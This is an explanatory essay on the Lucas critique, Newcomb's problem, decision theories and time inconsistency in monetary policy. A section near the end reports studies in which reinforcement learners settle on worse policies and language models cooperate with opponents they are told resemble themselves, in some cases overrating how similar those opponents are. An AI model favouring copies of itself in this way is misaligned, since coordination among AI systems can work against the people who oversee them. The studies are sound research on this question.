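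This undermines the earlier reviews. If twenty studies had used the standard test on an inflation equation like this one, about two would have detected a break if the critique applied in every case, and about one if it applied in none. A reviewer could hardly tell these outcomes apart. The figures come from one model and one change of policy, so tests of other relations, such as the demand for money, may have detected breaks more reliably. But even many studies that found no break are weak evidence against the critique unless we know how likely each was to detect one.

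With real US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test again found no break in output or inflation. The version that allows for calmer data found a break in each equation: the interest rate in the third quarter of 1980, inflation in the second quarter of 1981 and output in the second quarter of 1983. This order suggests that the public responded to the Fed with a delay, and the timing roughly agrees with Blanchard's date for the Phillips curve. But the tests can't show why the relations changed, and other events in the US economy in those years could have changed them.

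Even an obvious break in an estimated relation might be too small to affect a decision, so the policymaker needs to know its size. In the simulated economy, inflation became much less persistent and its standard deviation fell by two thirds, but in Rudebusch's realistic cases the relation for output barely changed. The size of the break therefore depends on which relation the policymaker uses and how far the new policy departs from the old one.

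### Interventions too small to change beliefs

Central banks rarely do anything like what the Fed did in 1979. They usually decide whether to raise or lower interest rates by a quarter of a point, and the public has seen many such decisions. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when the critique does not apply to a forecast for this kind of decision.

In their model, the central bank switches at random between a regime of low money growth, which lasts 30 years on average, and one of high money growth, which lasts 10. People know that both regimes exist but have to infer the current one from what the central bank does. A policy decision therefore has two effects. The *direct effect* is what happens if people keep believing that the current regime is in place. The *expectations-formation effect* is the additional effect if the decision leads them to suspect that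 the regime has changed. An ordinary statistical model estimated on data from one regime captures only the direct effect.

Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect is within the range that people are used to. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_K be the surprises in policy over the next K months, measured in standard deviations, and let C_s be the effect of a surprise of size 1 on output (or any other variable) s months later. The measure is

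(C₀e_K + C₁e_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}e₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

The numerator is the direct effect after K months. The denominator is the standard deviation of that effect when surprises occur at random, as they normally do. Values near 2 or beyond mean that people would rarely see an effect this large in the current regime, so they may conclude that the regime has ended.

Suppose every C is the same and K is 12. A single surprise of 3 standard deviations gives 3/√12 = 0.87, which is modest. Surprises of half a standard deviation in the same direction every month give 6/√12 = 1.73, which is close to the limit. In Leeper and Zha's model, too, a small but persistent intervention was more likely to upset the forecasts than a large but brief one.

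The reason is how people learn. Imagine they are 99% sure that the low-growth regime is in force, and that each month's money growth is twice as likely under the other regime. After one month they are still 98% sure. After seven months the odds have gone from 99 to 1 to 99 to 128, and they think the regime has probably changed. (This ignores the small chance of a real switch during those months.)

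Leeper and Zha applied the measure to a statistical model of the postwar US economy and to policies that Fed officials might have considered. Many of the routine policies were modest, yet they changed the forecasts enough to matter for a decision. Leeper and Zha recommend skepticism about the model's forecasts for policies that were not modest. But a large value of the measure doesn't always mean that the forecasts are unreliable. If the two regimes are very similar, people may switch their beliefs from one to the other without changing their behavior much.

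In the terms of the crossing example, a modest intervention is an act, and the forecast for it is an act-level calculation. The calculation is correct as long as people don't learn anything about the policy from the act.

Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis until 2015, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Practical Policy Evaluation* (2018), he asks how an official should make one decision in a long series, a question John Cochrane considers badly posed. Kocherlakota answers that the official can usually find the best choice without a structural model, by using regression to estimate from past data how outcomes varied with past choices.

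His argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that officials' preferences vary in ways the public can't observe, and by enough to produce any possible choice. When the Fed raises rates by more than people expected, they can attribute this to officials being unusually worried about inflation that month. They then have no reason to revise their view of how the Fed generally behaves, so their response to a given choice stays the same. The second assumption is that, given what the official knows, these changes in preferences affect the economy only through the choice itself, so that past decisions resemble a series of experiments.

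The coin-flip trial at the crossing was an experiment of this kind, so it could measure the effect of slowing one car but not the effect of changing the rule. Kocherlakota accepts the equivalent limit. In his version of Lucas's example of taxes and consumption, the government sets each period's tax according to preferences it can't change, so none of the new tax policies Lucas considered are possible.

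The assumption about preferences is the weaker of the two. It requires people to attribute even an extreme choice to an unusual mood among officials, whereas in Leeper and Zha's model they would begin to suspect a new regime. Extreme choices are also rare, so a regression has little data on them. Kocherlakota suggests filling such gaps with simple assumptions, for example that doubling an increase doubles its effect.

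### Reproducing a new rule from past surprises

Neither approach can evaluate a new rule. In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a method that can, and it still doesn't require a complete model of the economy. It does require that policy affect private behavior only through the path that people expect the policy instrument to follow (Wang 2026, *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*). Households that expect interest rates of 4% this year and 3% next year must behave the same way whether those rates follow from a new rule or from a one-time decision under the old one.

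An example with two years and invented numbers shows how this helps. Under the old rule, the central bank keeps its interest rate constant when there is a boom. It is now considering a rule that raises the rate by half a point for each 1% by which output is above normal. The bank has never followed this rule, but it has occasionally surprised people, either by raising the rate for one year or by announcing that it would raise it the year after. From those occasions economists have estimated how output responds:

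| | Output this year | Output next year |
|---|---|---|
| Boom, with no change in the interest rate | +3.25% | +1.5% |
| Surprise increase of 1 point, this year only | −1% | 0 |
| Announcement of a 1-point increase next year | −0.5% | −1% |

Let a be the increase this year and b the increase announced for next year. The new rule requires each to be half of that year's output gap:

a = 0.5 × (3.25 − a − 0.5b)

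b = 0.5 × (1.5 − b)

The solution is b = 0.5 and a = 1. Output is then 3.25 − 1 − 0.25 = 2% above normal this year and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1% above normal next year, and the interest rate rises by 1 point and then half a point, as the rule prescribes. People who knew that the bank had adopted the new rule would expect this path, and since only the expected path matters to them, they would behave this way. The economists have therefore predicted the effect of a rule without observing it and without needing to know why a rate increase lowers output.

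The calculation would be wrong without the announcements. If the economists had data only on surprise increases that took effect immediately, they could still imitate the rule by assuming one surprise this year and another next year. But people would not expect next year's increase, so it would not reduce their spending now. The calculation would therefore put this year's output at 2.17% above normal instead of the correct 2%.

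Wang calls this a sequential design, because people are surprised again in each period, and contrasts it with a one-shot design, in which they know the whole path from the start. He considers the sequential design most credible for short periods and moderate interventions. In one application, he estimates what would have happened if the Fed had begun raising interest rates in November 2021 instead of February 2022, the date he uses for the actual start. Inflation would have fallen further, but output would have contracted more deeply and for longer. Assuming more months of early increases makes it less plausible that each one would have surprised people.

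### When the shortcut fails

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, encountered this problem in a realistic case. They took the position of an official at the start of 2006 choosing a path for the Fed's interest rate over the next eight quarters. With period-by-period surprises, the recommended rates were much higher than those the Fed actually set. To produce that path, the Fed would have had to surprise the public by a large amount for several quarters in a row. People would have caught on, so the assumption behind the recommendation was hard to believe.

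Announcing the path avoids this, but then the public has to believe that the central bank will follow it, even though the bank may later be tempted not to. Economists also need to have observed enough kinds of announcement in the past. Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify only three kinds of policy shock for a path of eight quarters, so they could set the expected rate for only some of those quarters. When they treated the estimated responses as exact, the two methods recommended paths that differed in shape and sign. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates gave steadier advice, a moderate increase followed by cuts.

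McKay and Wolf's condition fails in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, because a rule that makes the general price level steadier changes how sellers respond to every later surprise, even if the expected path of the interest rate stays the same. Responses estimated under the old rule would then be wrong under the new one, and no combination of them would correct the error.

Martin Beraja's work, also from 2023, shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. His method relies on groups of models that fit the data equally well under the old rule and also agree about the new one, so an economist doesn't have to choose between them. According to Wang, both Beraja's approach and McKay and Wolf's need restrictions on the form of the model. The households that hold cash show what can happen without such restrictions. Under the old rule, households that respond to next quarter's expected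 rate and households that respond to the current rate can produce identical data, with both reducing their cash by 1.8% for each point the rate rises. Under the new rule, the first group reduces its cash by only 1% per point, while the second still reduces its cash by 1.8%. More data on ordinary rate changes under the old rule would never reveal which group the economist is observing. An announcement that the bank will raise the rate by a point next quarter would, because only the first group would reduce its cash today.

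## Newcomb's problem and the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the modeler has finished responding before the agent acts, and the agent acts only once. Pedestrians, firms and bond traders, by contrast, need time to learn about a new policy, so economists can watch them adjust. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored one answer and 21.3% the other. Much of the dispute is about what would stay the same if the agent chose differently.

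A player sees two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if the player seemed likely to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has been right in 99% of past cases, and the player knows all of this except the prediction itself. (A government that considers surprising the public with inflation is in a similar position.)

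A predictor can be right 99% of the time without being able to tell one player from another. If 99 out of 100 players take both boxes and the predictor expects this of everyone, it reaches that accuracy, but the opaque box is always empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. A version by the philosopher Howard Sobel, which Barnett quotes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, meets this condition. Its predictor tested 200 people, half of whom took one box and half of whom took both, and was wrong about only one person.

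### Three calculations

Let m be the probability that the opaque box contains the million. An act-level intervention sets the player's choice and leaves the contents alone, so m is the same for both options. The player can expect

one box: 1,000,000m

both boxes: 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both is $1,000 better, whatever m is.

Conditioning treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Among players who take one box, 99% find the million, and among those who take both, 1% do:

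one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

A policy-level intervention sets the rule by which the player decides and lets the prediction depend on that rule. If the predictor recognizes either rule 99% of the time, the results are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as with conditioning. But the two methods make different assumptions and can give different results for other predictors.

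| Calculation | Theory that uses it | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Act-level intervention | Causal decision theory | The contents of the opaque box |
| Conditioning | Evidential decision theory | The predictor's accuracy for people who make each choice |
| Policy-level intervention | Functional decision theory | The way the prediction depends on the player's policy |

### The case for each theory

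Under causal decision theory, the player should choose the act with the best effects. Its supporters point out that the opaque box already contains the $1,000,000 or it doesn't. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. A friend who could see into the opaque box would recommend taking both in either case. The usual objection is that people who reason this way almost always get $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box almost always get $1,000,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards people for being the kind who take one box, and that by the time someone faces the boxes, it is too late to earn the reward.

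Evidential decision theory tells the player to choose the act that would be the best news. Its supporters deny that a choice can reveal only what it causes. If people who face a full box choose differently from people who face an empty one, then the choice is evidence about the box, and Everitt and colleagues describe the theory as using that evidence whether or not there is a causal connection. The predictor doesn't need to be nearly as good as 99%. With accuracy R, one box is better when

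1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

which is true for any R above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues suggest that spouses, parents and employers often predict people better than chance, so problems with this structure may be fairly common.

They also describe a case that makes evidential decision theory look bad. A parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be enjoyable and can't give you the parasite, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have it. Under evidential decision theory, you shouldn't pet the kitten, because doing so would be evidence that you have the parasite. This resembles the logs from human drivers at the crossing, which made slowing look bad because drivers slowed more on busy streets. Evidential theorists often reply that you can already feel how fond you are of cats, and once you take that into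 account, petting the kitten is no further evidence that you have the parasite.

Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, the player should choose the output that their decision procedure should give wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues for the theory on the grounds that a good decision procedure is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same problem. If a player's procedure actually returns "both boxes", then asking what would happen if they took one box means asking what would happen if the procedure returned "one box". Supporters add that an accurate predictor has worked out what the procedure returns, so if it returned "one box", the prediction would also have been different.

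Functional decision theory has its most surprising consequence when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the player, on seeing it there, would take just that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory does too, because the player can already see whether the million is there and the choice gives no further evidence about it. Players who follow either theory average $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that players who could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the million is there would average $990,010. Functional decision theory recommends acting as if one had made that commitment. Its critics find it hard to accept that someone who can see both sums should leave $1,000 behind when taking it would no longer cost them anything.

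### What the predictor reads

The standard story doesn't explain how the predictor achieves 99% accuracy. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) takes the position of a policymaker who could get everyone to decide the same way, for example through education, and asks which way of deciding would give people the most money on average. He shows that the answer depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy.

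Suppose that half of all players studied economics and half studied literature, and that 99% of the economists currently take both boxes while 99% of the literature graduates take only the opaque box. The predictor looks only at each player's degree. It fills the opaque box for literature graduates and leaves it empty for economists. Its predictions are right for 99% of the players who take both boxes and 99% of those who take one, as the problem requires.

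Suppose a course now persuades every player to take one box. Nobody's degree changes, so the economists still find an empty box. Half the players get $1,000,000 and half get nothing, for an average of $500,000. If the course had persuaded everyone to take both boxes, the average would have been $501,000. The predictor's accuracy falls to 50% either way. The earlier 99% accuracy was a reduced-form relation, which held only while economists and literature graduates kept choosing as they had before.

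A predictor could also read signals that change with how a player decides. Sjölander mentions eye movements, body language and neural activity. If the predictor recognizes the new way of deciding as reliably as the old one, its accuracy stays at 99% after the course. One-boxers then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

Between these extremes, suppose the probability of a "both boxes" prediction rises by Δ when everyone switches from taking one box to taking both. Each player gains $1,000 from the switch but loses $1,000,000Δ on average, so taking both is the better policy only if Δ is below 0.001.

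That threshold is very low. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on the player's degree in 98% of cases and reads the decision process without error in the other 2%. If everyone takes one box, 51% of the opaque boxes are full and the average payout is $510,000. If everyone takes both, 49% are full and the average is $491,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $19,000 on average, even though Δ is only 0.02.

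Before the course, this predictor would have been right 99.02% of the time, against 99% for the one who looks only at degrees. Telling them apart by overall accuracy would take about a million past cases. Looking at the few players who didn't choose as their degree suggested would be quicker, because the predictor who looks only at degrees gets all of them wrong, while the other gets 2% right.

Conditioning applies the same threshold of 0.001 to a different quantity, which is how much more often the predictor expected "both boxes" from people who took both than from people who took one. In the past data this difference is at least 0.98 for each predictor, so conditioning recommends taking one box against either predictor. This is the wrong policy against the predictor who looks only at degrees, because changing how people choose has no effect on that predictor's predictions, even though choices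 and predictions are correlated.

An economist who knew that the predictor looks only at degrees would know that the opaque box is empty. Taking one box would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000, so evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both. The theories can disagree only if players don't know what the predictor bases its prediction on. Neal makes this a condition of the problem by requiring that nothing a player knows can change the probability that the prediction is right, given the player's choice.

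A causal theorist can accept Sjölander's calculations and still take both boxes. Sjölander measures how well people do when a policymaker changes the way everyone decides, and that change comes before the prediction. A player in front of the boxes chooses only an act, not the way they decide, just as a government that grants a tax credit for one year chooses only that measure, not the rule that governs it.

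Neal defends causal decision theory by considering which predictors could exist. He argues that any predictor people could build today would rely on statistical patterns, and that players facing one should take both boxes. Nearly perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, which may never be possible. If such a simulation is possible and would be conscious, someone thinking about the boxes can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation.

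Suppose the player thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, and cares only about how much money the real player gets. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If they are real, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better in expectation by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. This is an act-level calculation, because the simulated choice causes the prediction. Neal concludes that causal decision theory is right about both kinds of predictor. He acknowledges that some people will think the simulation breaks the problem's rule that the choice can't affect the contents of the box.

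### The graph and the randomized trial

MacDermott and colleagues' mechanized graph of Newcomb's problem has the same layout as the one for the crossing, with the player's decision rule in place of the car's policy and the predictor's method in place of the pedestrians' habit. The graph also shows that conditioning on the player taking one box gives us information about the rule, and through it about the prediction and the money. Intervening on the act blocks this indirect route because it cuts the arrow from the rule to the act.

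When both boxes are transparent, the player sees the contents before choosing, so the graph needs another arrow, from the prediction to the act. Once we condition on what the player sees, the act gives no further information about the prediction, so evidential decision theory no longer provides a reason to take one box. A policy-level intervention can still affect whether the million is in the box, because it evaluates the whole rule without assuming that the player has already seen the contents.

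This version also shows why the prediction has to depend on the player's rule and not on the act. If the predictor fills the box only when it expects the player to take one box, and the player takes both boxes when the million is there and one box when it isn't, the prediction will always be wrong. A prediction of what the player would do *on seeing a full box* avoids this problem because it concerns the player's rule, so the player can't falsify it by reacting to the contents.

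As at the crossing, a randomized trial measures the effect of the act only if the predictor can't foresee the assignment. If the predictor sees the list of assignments before filling the boxes, the players told to take one box get $1,000,000 each and the others get $1,000. An analyst who overlooked this might report that taking one box causes a gain of $999,000. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a policy by randomly assigning decision rules. The experimenter would have to assign them before the predictor examines the players.

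### Two copies of one program

A policy-level intervention is ambiguous if several agents run on the same code. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two programs with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Neither can observe or influence the other. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 points and the other earns nothing.

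One could take the intervention to mean a physical change to one machine, so that this copy follows a new policy and the other doesn't. Let c be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Then the first copy can expect

cooperate: 3c

defect: 4c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 + 3c

Defecting is 1 point better whatever c is, just as taking both boxes is always $1,000 better.

One could also take it to mean a change in what the code does wherever it runs. Both copies then change together, so cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical notion of causation, and functional decision theory depends on it. Choosing a policy is enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't justify cooperating with a twin unless one also accepts logical causation:

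| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Evidential decision theory | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Policy-level intervention, physical causation | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional decision theory | one box | one box | cooperate |

Nobody knows how to measure logical causation. It is easy to imagine what would happen if the same code returned a different answer in both places, but much harder to say what else would change if the other program were only similar, or if a predictor used a rough summary of the code. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say, even in principle, how an agent would find this out by observation or experiment. They suggest conditioning on the decision rule instead, which requires only data on how agents with different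 rules have fared. As the case of the economics graduates shows, such data can mislead if the rules are correlated with something else the predictor uses.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to prefer those that earn more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when the environment responds to the learner's policy as well as its actions. They studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others.

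In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing and the other box holds 5. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

A learner that takes one box with probability p = 0.9 averages 9 points when it does so and 14 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. When p has fallen to 0.5, the averages are 5 and 10, so p keeps falling. When p is close to 0, they are about 0 and 5. Taking both is 5 points better at every stage, but the learner's overall average, 5 + 5p, has fallen from 9.5 to about 5. It would average 10 if it always took one box.

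Bell and colleagues proved that this is true of such learners in general. A learner that keeps exploring and whose estimates become accurate can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best for an agent already following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, although the best policy is to take one. The learner has accurate data on each action but compares the actions under its current policy, as the analyst at the crossing did.

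The result depends on whether the predictor can foresee each act or only its probability. If it predicts every act with 99% accuracy, including those the learner picks at random, then with the usual sums the learner averages $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it learns to take one. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that knows only the probabilities more realistic for AI. Someone with access to a program's source code could work out how likely each action is, but the program can still use random numbers to keep the particular choice unpredictable.

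Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects the traveler to be. The traveler survives only by being in the other city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't do this. Once it favors Damascus, Death goes there more often, the learner's estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, and it switches. Bell and colleagues also simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, in which the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learners cycled through the options, and the cycles kept getting longer.

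The same theorem applies to twins. If a learner plays against an opponent that always has the same policy, it can settle only on a policy that is an equilibrium when both players follow it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting and earning 1 point instead of 3. (Rivals with different policies that learn from each other are a harder case.)

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues report that learners that do this usually end up with the best of the policies they consider. The researchers don't know how practical this would be at scale, since there are far more policies than actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents an agent that judges policies by their worst-case expected reward, but only for small problems in which the agent makes a single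 decision at a time.

### How language models choose

Language models learn from text as well as from rewards, and the text includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. So one can't infer from Bell and colleagues' theorem which option they will choose. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes a test from June 2025 in which every model took one box. DTBench, from Redwood Research, is a newer and larger test of this kind. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions about the reasoning in such problems, all with objectively correct answers, and 130 that ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box.

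More capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and others had found the same trend. The correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads models to this view, because more capable models may also have learned from different texts.

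Kundu and colleagues put nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma and gave each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to it. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 60% to 80%.

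Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player, as a causal theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and returned to defecting as the score approached 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each model gave only ten answers at each score, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between always defecting and always cooperating is clear.

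The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. Their written reasoning nearly always mentioned maximizing their own payoff, and rarely the total for both players. As the score rose, they more often argued that similar players would reach the same decision. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, which leaves open what happens the rest of the time. With the payoffs of the twin example and a score of b, the two assumptions that Kundu and colleagues observed give different answers:

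| If the other player doesn't copy my choice, they will | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Cooperate if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| defect anyway | 3b | 1 | 1/3 |
| do the opposite | 3b | 4 − 3b | 2/3 |

Most models made the first assumption. Either way, cooperating makes sense only if the score still predicts the other player's choice in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested how sensitive the models were to this by basing the score on different sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, science and personality tests. The choice of questions had little or no effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to random scores.

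Kundu and colleagues also let the models judge similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning. The models then cooperated much more consistently, but they also tended to rate one another as highly similar. A model that cooperates because it overestimates similarity will lose to any opponent that defects. GPT 5.4 mini defected even when the similarity score was 100%.

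## Surprise inflation and the forecasting public

A central bank that creates more inflation than people expect can raise employment for a while. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a bank which does this whenever it seems worthwhile ends up with more inflation and no more employment. Others later recognized the bank's situation as a practical case of Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor. The comparison holds well for a single year but less well over many years, because people see what the bank did and forecast again.

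### Four outcomes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, made the argument with a diagram. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, used a formula that is easier to calculate with. If one of its two constants is set to 1, it is

loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value of a surprise. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation gets. The second is the benefit of a surprise, which may be extra employment or revenue. Barro and Gordon point out that each 1% of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of the US public debt by about $10 billion. They also assume that the bank wants what the public wants. Taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone,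 so a surprise can benefit even the people it fools.

People form their expectations first, for example when they sign wage contracts, and then the bank acts. With πᵉ fixed, a little more inflation is worthwhile until π reaches b, whatever people expected. For b = 4, the losses are

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Inflation of 4% | −8 | 8 |

In either column, the bank's loss is 8 lower if it inflates. But people know b and can work this out too, so they expect 4%. The inflation then surprises no one, and the bank's loss is 8.

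Suppose the bank can bind itself to a rule before people form their expectations. People then expect whatever the rule prescribes, so the second term disappears and the loss is ½π². The best rule is zero inflation, which gives a loss of 0. The first calculation uses an act-level intervention, and this one uses a policy-level intervention.

The commitment is hard to keep because, once people expect zero inflation, the bank can get its best result, the −8 in the table, by breaking its promise. If people suspect that it will, they expect 4% inflation, and a bank that keeps its promise anyway causes a recession and a loss of 16.

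Kydland and Prescott add that the act-level method fails even if people can only partly predict policy. If expected inflation rises by half a point for each point of inflation that a policy adds, the loss is ½π² − 4 × ½π, which is lowest at 2% inflation. A bank that takes expectations as given will still choose 4%.

### The best decision every time

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available at the time, given what has already happened and that policymakers will make later decisions in the same way. Economists computed such policies with optimal control theory, a method for steering systems whose behavior depends only on their present state and on past and present actions. An economy's behavior also depends on what people expect the government to do later.

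Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people build there anyway, protecting their houses with dams and levees is worth the cost. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. If the government could credibly refuse, it would never have to leave anyone unprotected, because nobody would live there. Patents are similar. Once an invention exists, the best decision is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would have had less reason to invent it. Few people would judge patent law only by what is best once the invention exists, and Kydland and Prescott thought it equally absurd to judge inflation policy that way.

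The problem can arise even when the official who makes these decisions weighs the entire future correctly. People's decisions today depend on what officials will do later, but those later officials will have no reason to consider this influence, because the decisions will already have been made.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that adjusts an investment tax credit to stabilize the economy. Its economists estimate how firms invest and choose the policy that would be best if firms kept behaving that way. Firms then change their behavior, so the economists estimate again, choose a new policy, and so on. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy more stable, but results worsened after the third. The process ended with a policy that was clearly worse than never changing the credit, roughly as if investment and the other targeted variables were 10% further off target.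 In another simulation, the process never settled, and each new policy made the fluctuations larger. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott found a simple rule that worked better, usually by a wide margin. Re-estimating after each change therefore doesn't solve the problem raised by the Lucas critique if the economists keep treating the latest estimates as fixed.

### The public in the predictor's place

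Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, applied Newcomb's problem to a government whose policy people try to anticipate. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, put the point more directly and called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Inflating corresponds to taking both boxes, and a public that expects no inflation corresponds to a full opaque box:

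| Newcomb's problem | Payoff | Monetary policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, opaque box full | $1,001,000 | Inflation that nobody expected | −8 |
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | No inflation, and none expected | 0 |
| Both boxes, opaque box empty | $1,000 | Inflation that everyone expected | 8 |
| One box, empty | $0 | No inflation when people expected it | 16 |

The outcomes rank in the same order in both, and the player and the bank each act after the prediction. Timing also matters in newer models in which firms change their prices only occasionally. Van Zandweghe and Wolman (2025), in *Inflation and the Timing of Actions With Discretionary Monetary Policy*, find that inflation in such a model is higher if the central bank moves last in each period, because it then takes that period's inflation as given.

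The amounts differ, though. The second box adds only $1,000, a thousandth of what the prediction is worth. A surprise is worth 8 to the bank, half of the 16 that depends on expectations. Suppose each person expects either 0% or 4% inflation, and a share R of them are right, whichever policy the bank follows. The average losses are

no inflation: 16(1 − R)

inflation of 4%: 8 − 16(1 − R)

Zero inflation is the better policy only if R, the accuracy of the public's forecast, is above 75%. The corresponding threshold in Newcomb's problem is 50.05%. The 75% threshold doesn't depend on b, because the value of a surprise and the cost of expected inflation are both proportional to b².

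The public may well pass this test just by knowing roughly what the bank wants. Similarly, a predictor who knew that a player was a convinced causal theorist could be right every time without a brain scan or a record of past successes. Only the average expectation matters in the formula, so guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low.

It matters what people base their forecasts on. If they only extrapolate from past inflation, as in the backward-looking equations that fitted US data so well, a new policy doesn't affect their expectations until they have seen its results. Such people resemble the predictor who looks only at a player's degree, except that the bank's actions gradually change the record they look at. Kydland and Prescott accepted that control theory would work in that case, since past inflation is part of the economy's present state. But they thought it implausible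 that people forecast this way, because a new administration with different priorities changes expectations immediately.

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who wants only to be right, people also have plans of their own. McGlone (1985), in *On Rational Expectations and Dynamic Games*, argues that wage setters with rational expectations must know how the central bank makes its decisions, and therefore how it would react to the wages they set. They can use that knowledge when they bargain.

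Game theorists would also ask whether the other side can still respond after the act. Suppose that, with probability p, the predictor can see the player's choice and then correct the contents of the opaque box. Taking one box is then better if p is above 0.001. For the central bank, p could be the probability that people can renegotiate wages as soon as they see the new policy. Inflating then gains 8 and loses 16p, so the bank should refrain if p is above one half. This is an ordinary causal argument, consistent with any of the decision theories. It applies far more often to monetary policy than to the opaque box, whose contents are usually fixed before the player chooses.

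### Reputation

The public's most important response to surprise inflation comes in the next period. Barro and Gordon let the game repeat and assume that people trust the bank's announced rule as long as inflation in the last period was what they expected. If it wasn't, people expect 4% inflation for one period and then trust the bank again.

Suppose the rule is zero inflation. If the bank breaks it, the bank gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period, when people expect 4%. The bank weights the next period by d, which is less than 1, so the gain outweighs the loss. People can work this out too, so they never believe the rule.

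They can believe a less ambitious one. Take d = 0.6 and a rule of 1% inflation, which has a loss of 0.5. If the bank creates 4% inflation when people expect 1%, its loss is 8 − 4 × 3 = −4, a gain of 4.5. In the next period it loses 8 instead of 0.5, and the difference of 7.5, multiplied by 0.6, is also 4.5. The bank has nothing to gain from cheating, and 1% is the lowest inflation it can credibly promise. In general, that rate is

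π = b(1 − d)/(1 + d)

With d = 0.9, it falls to about 0.2%.

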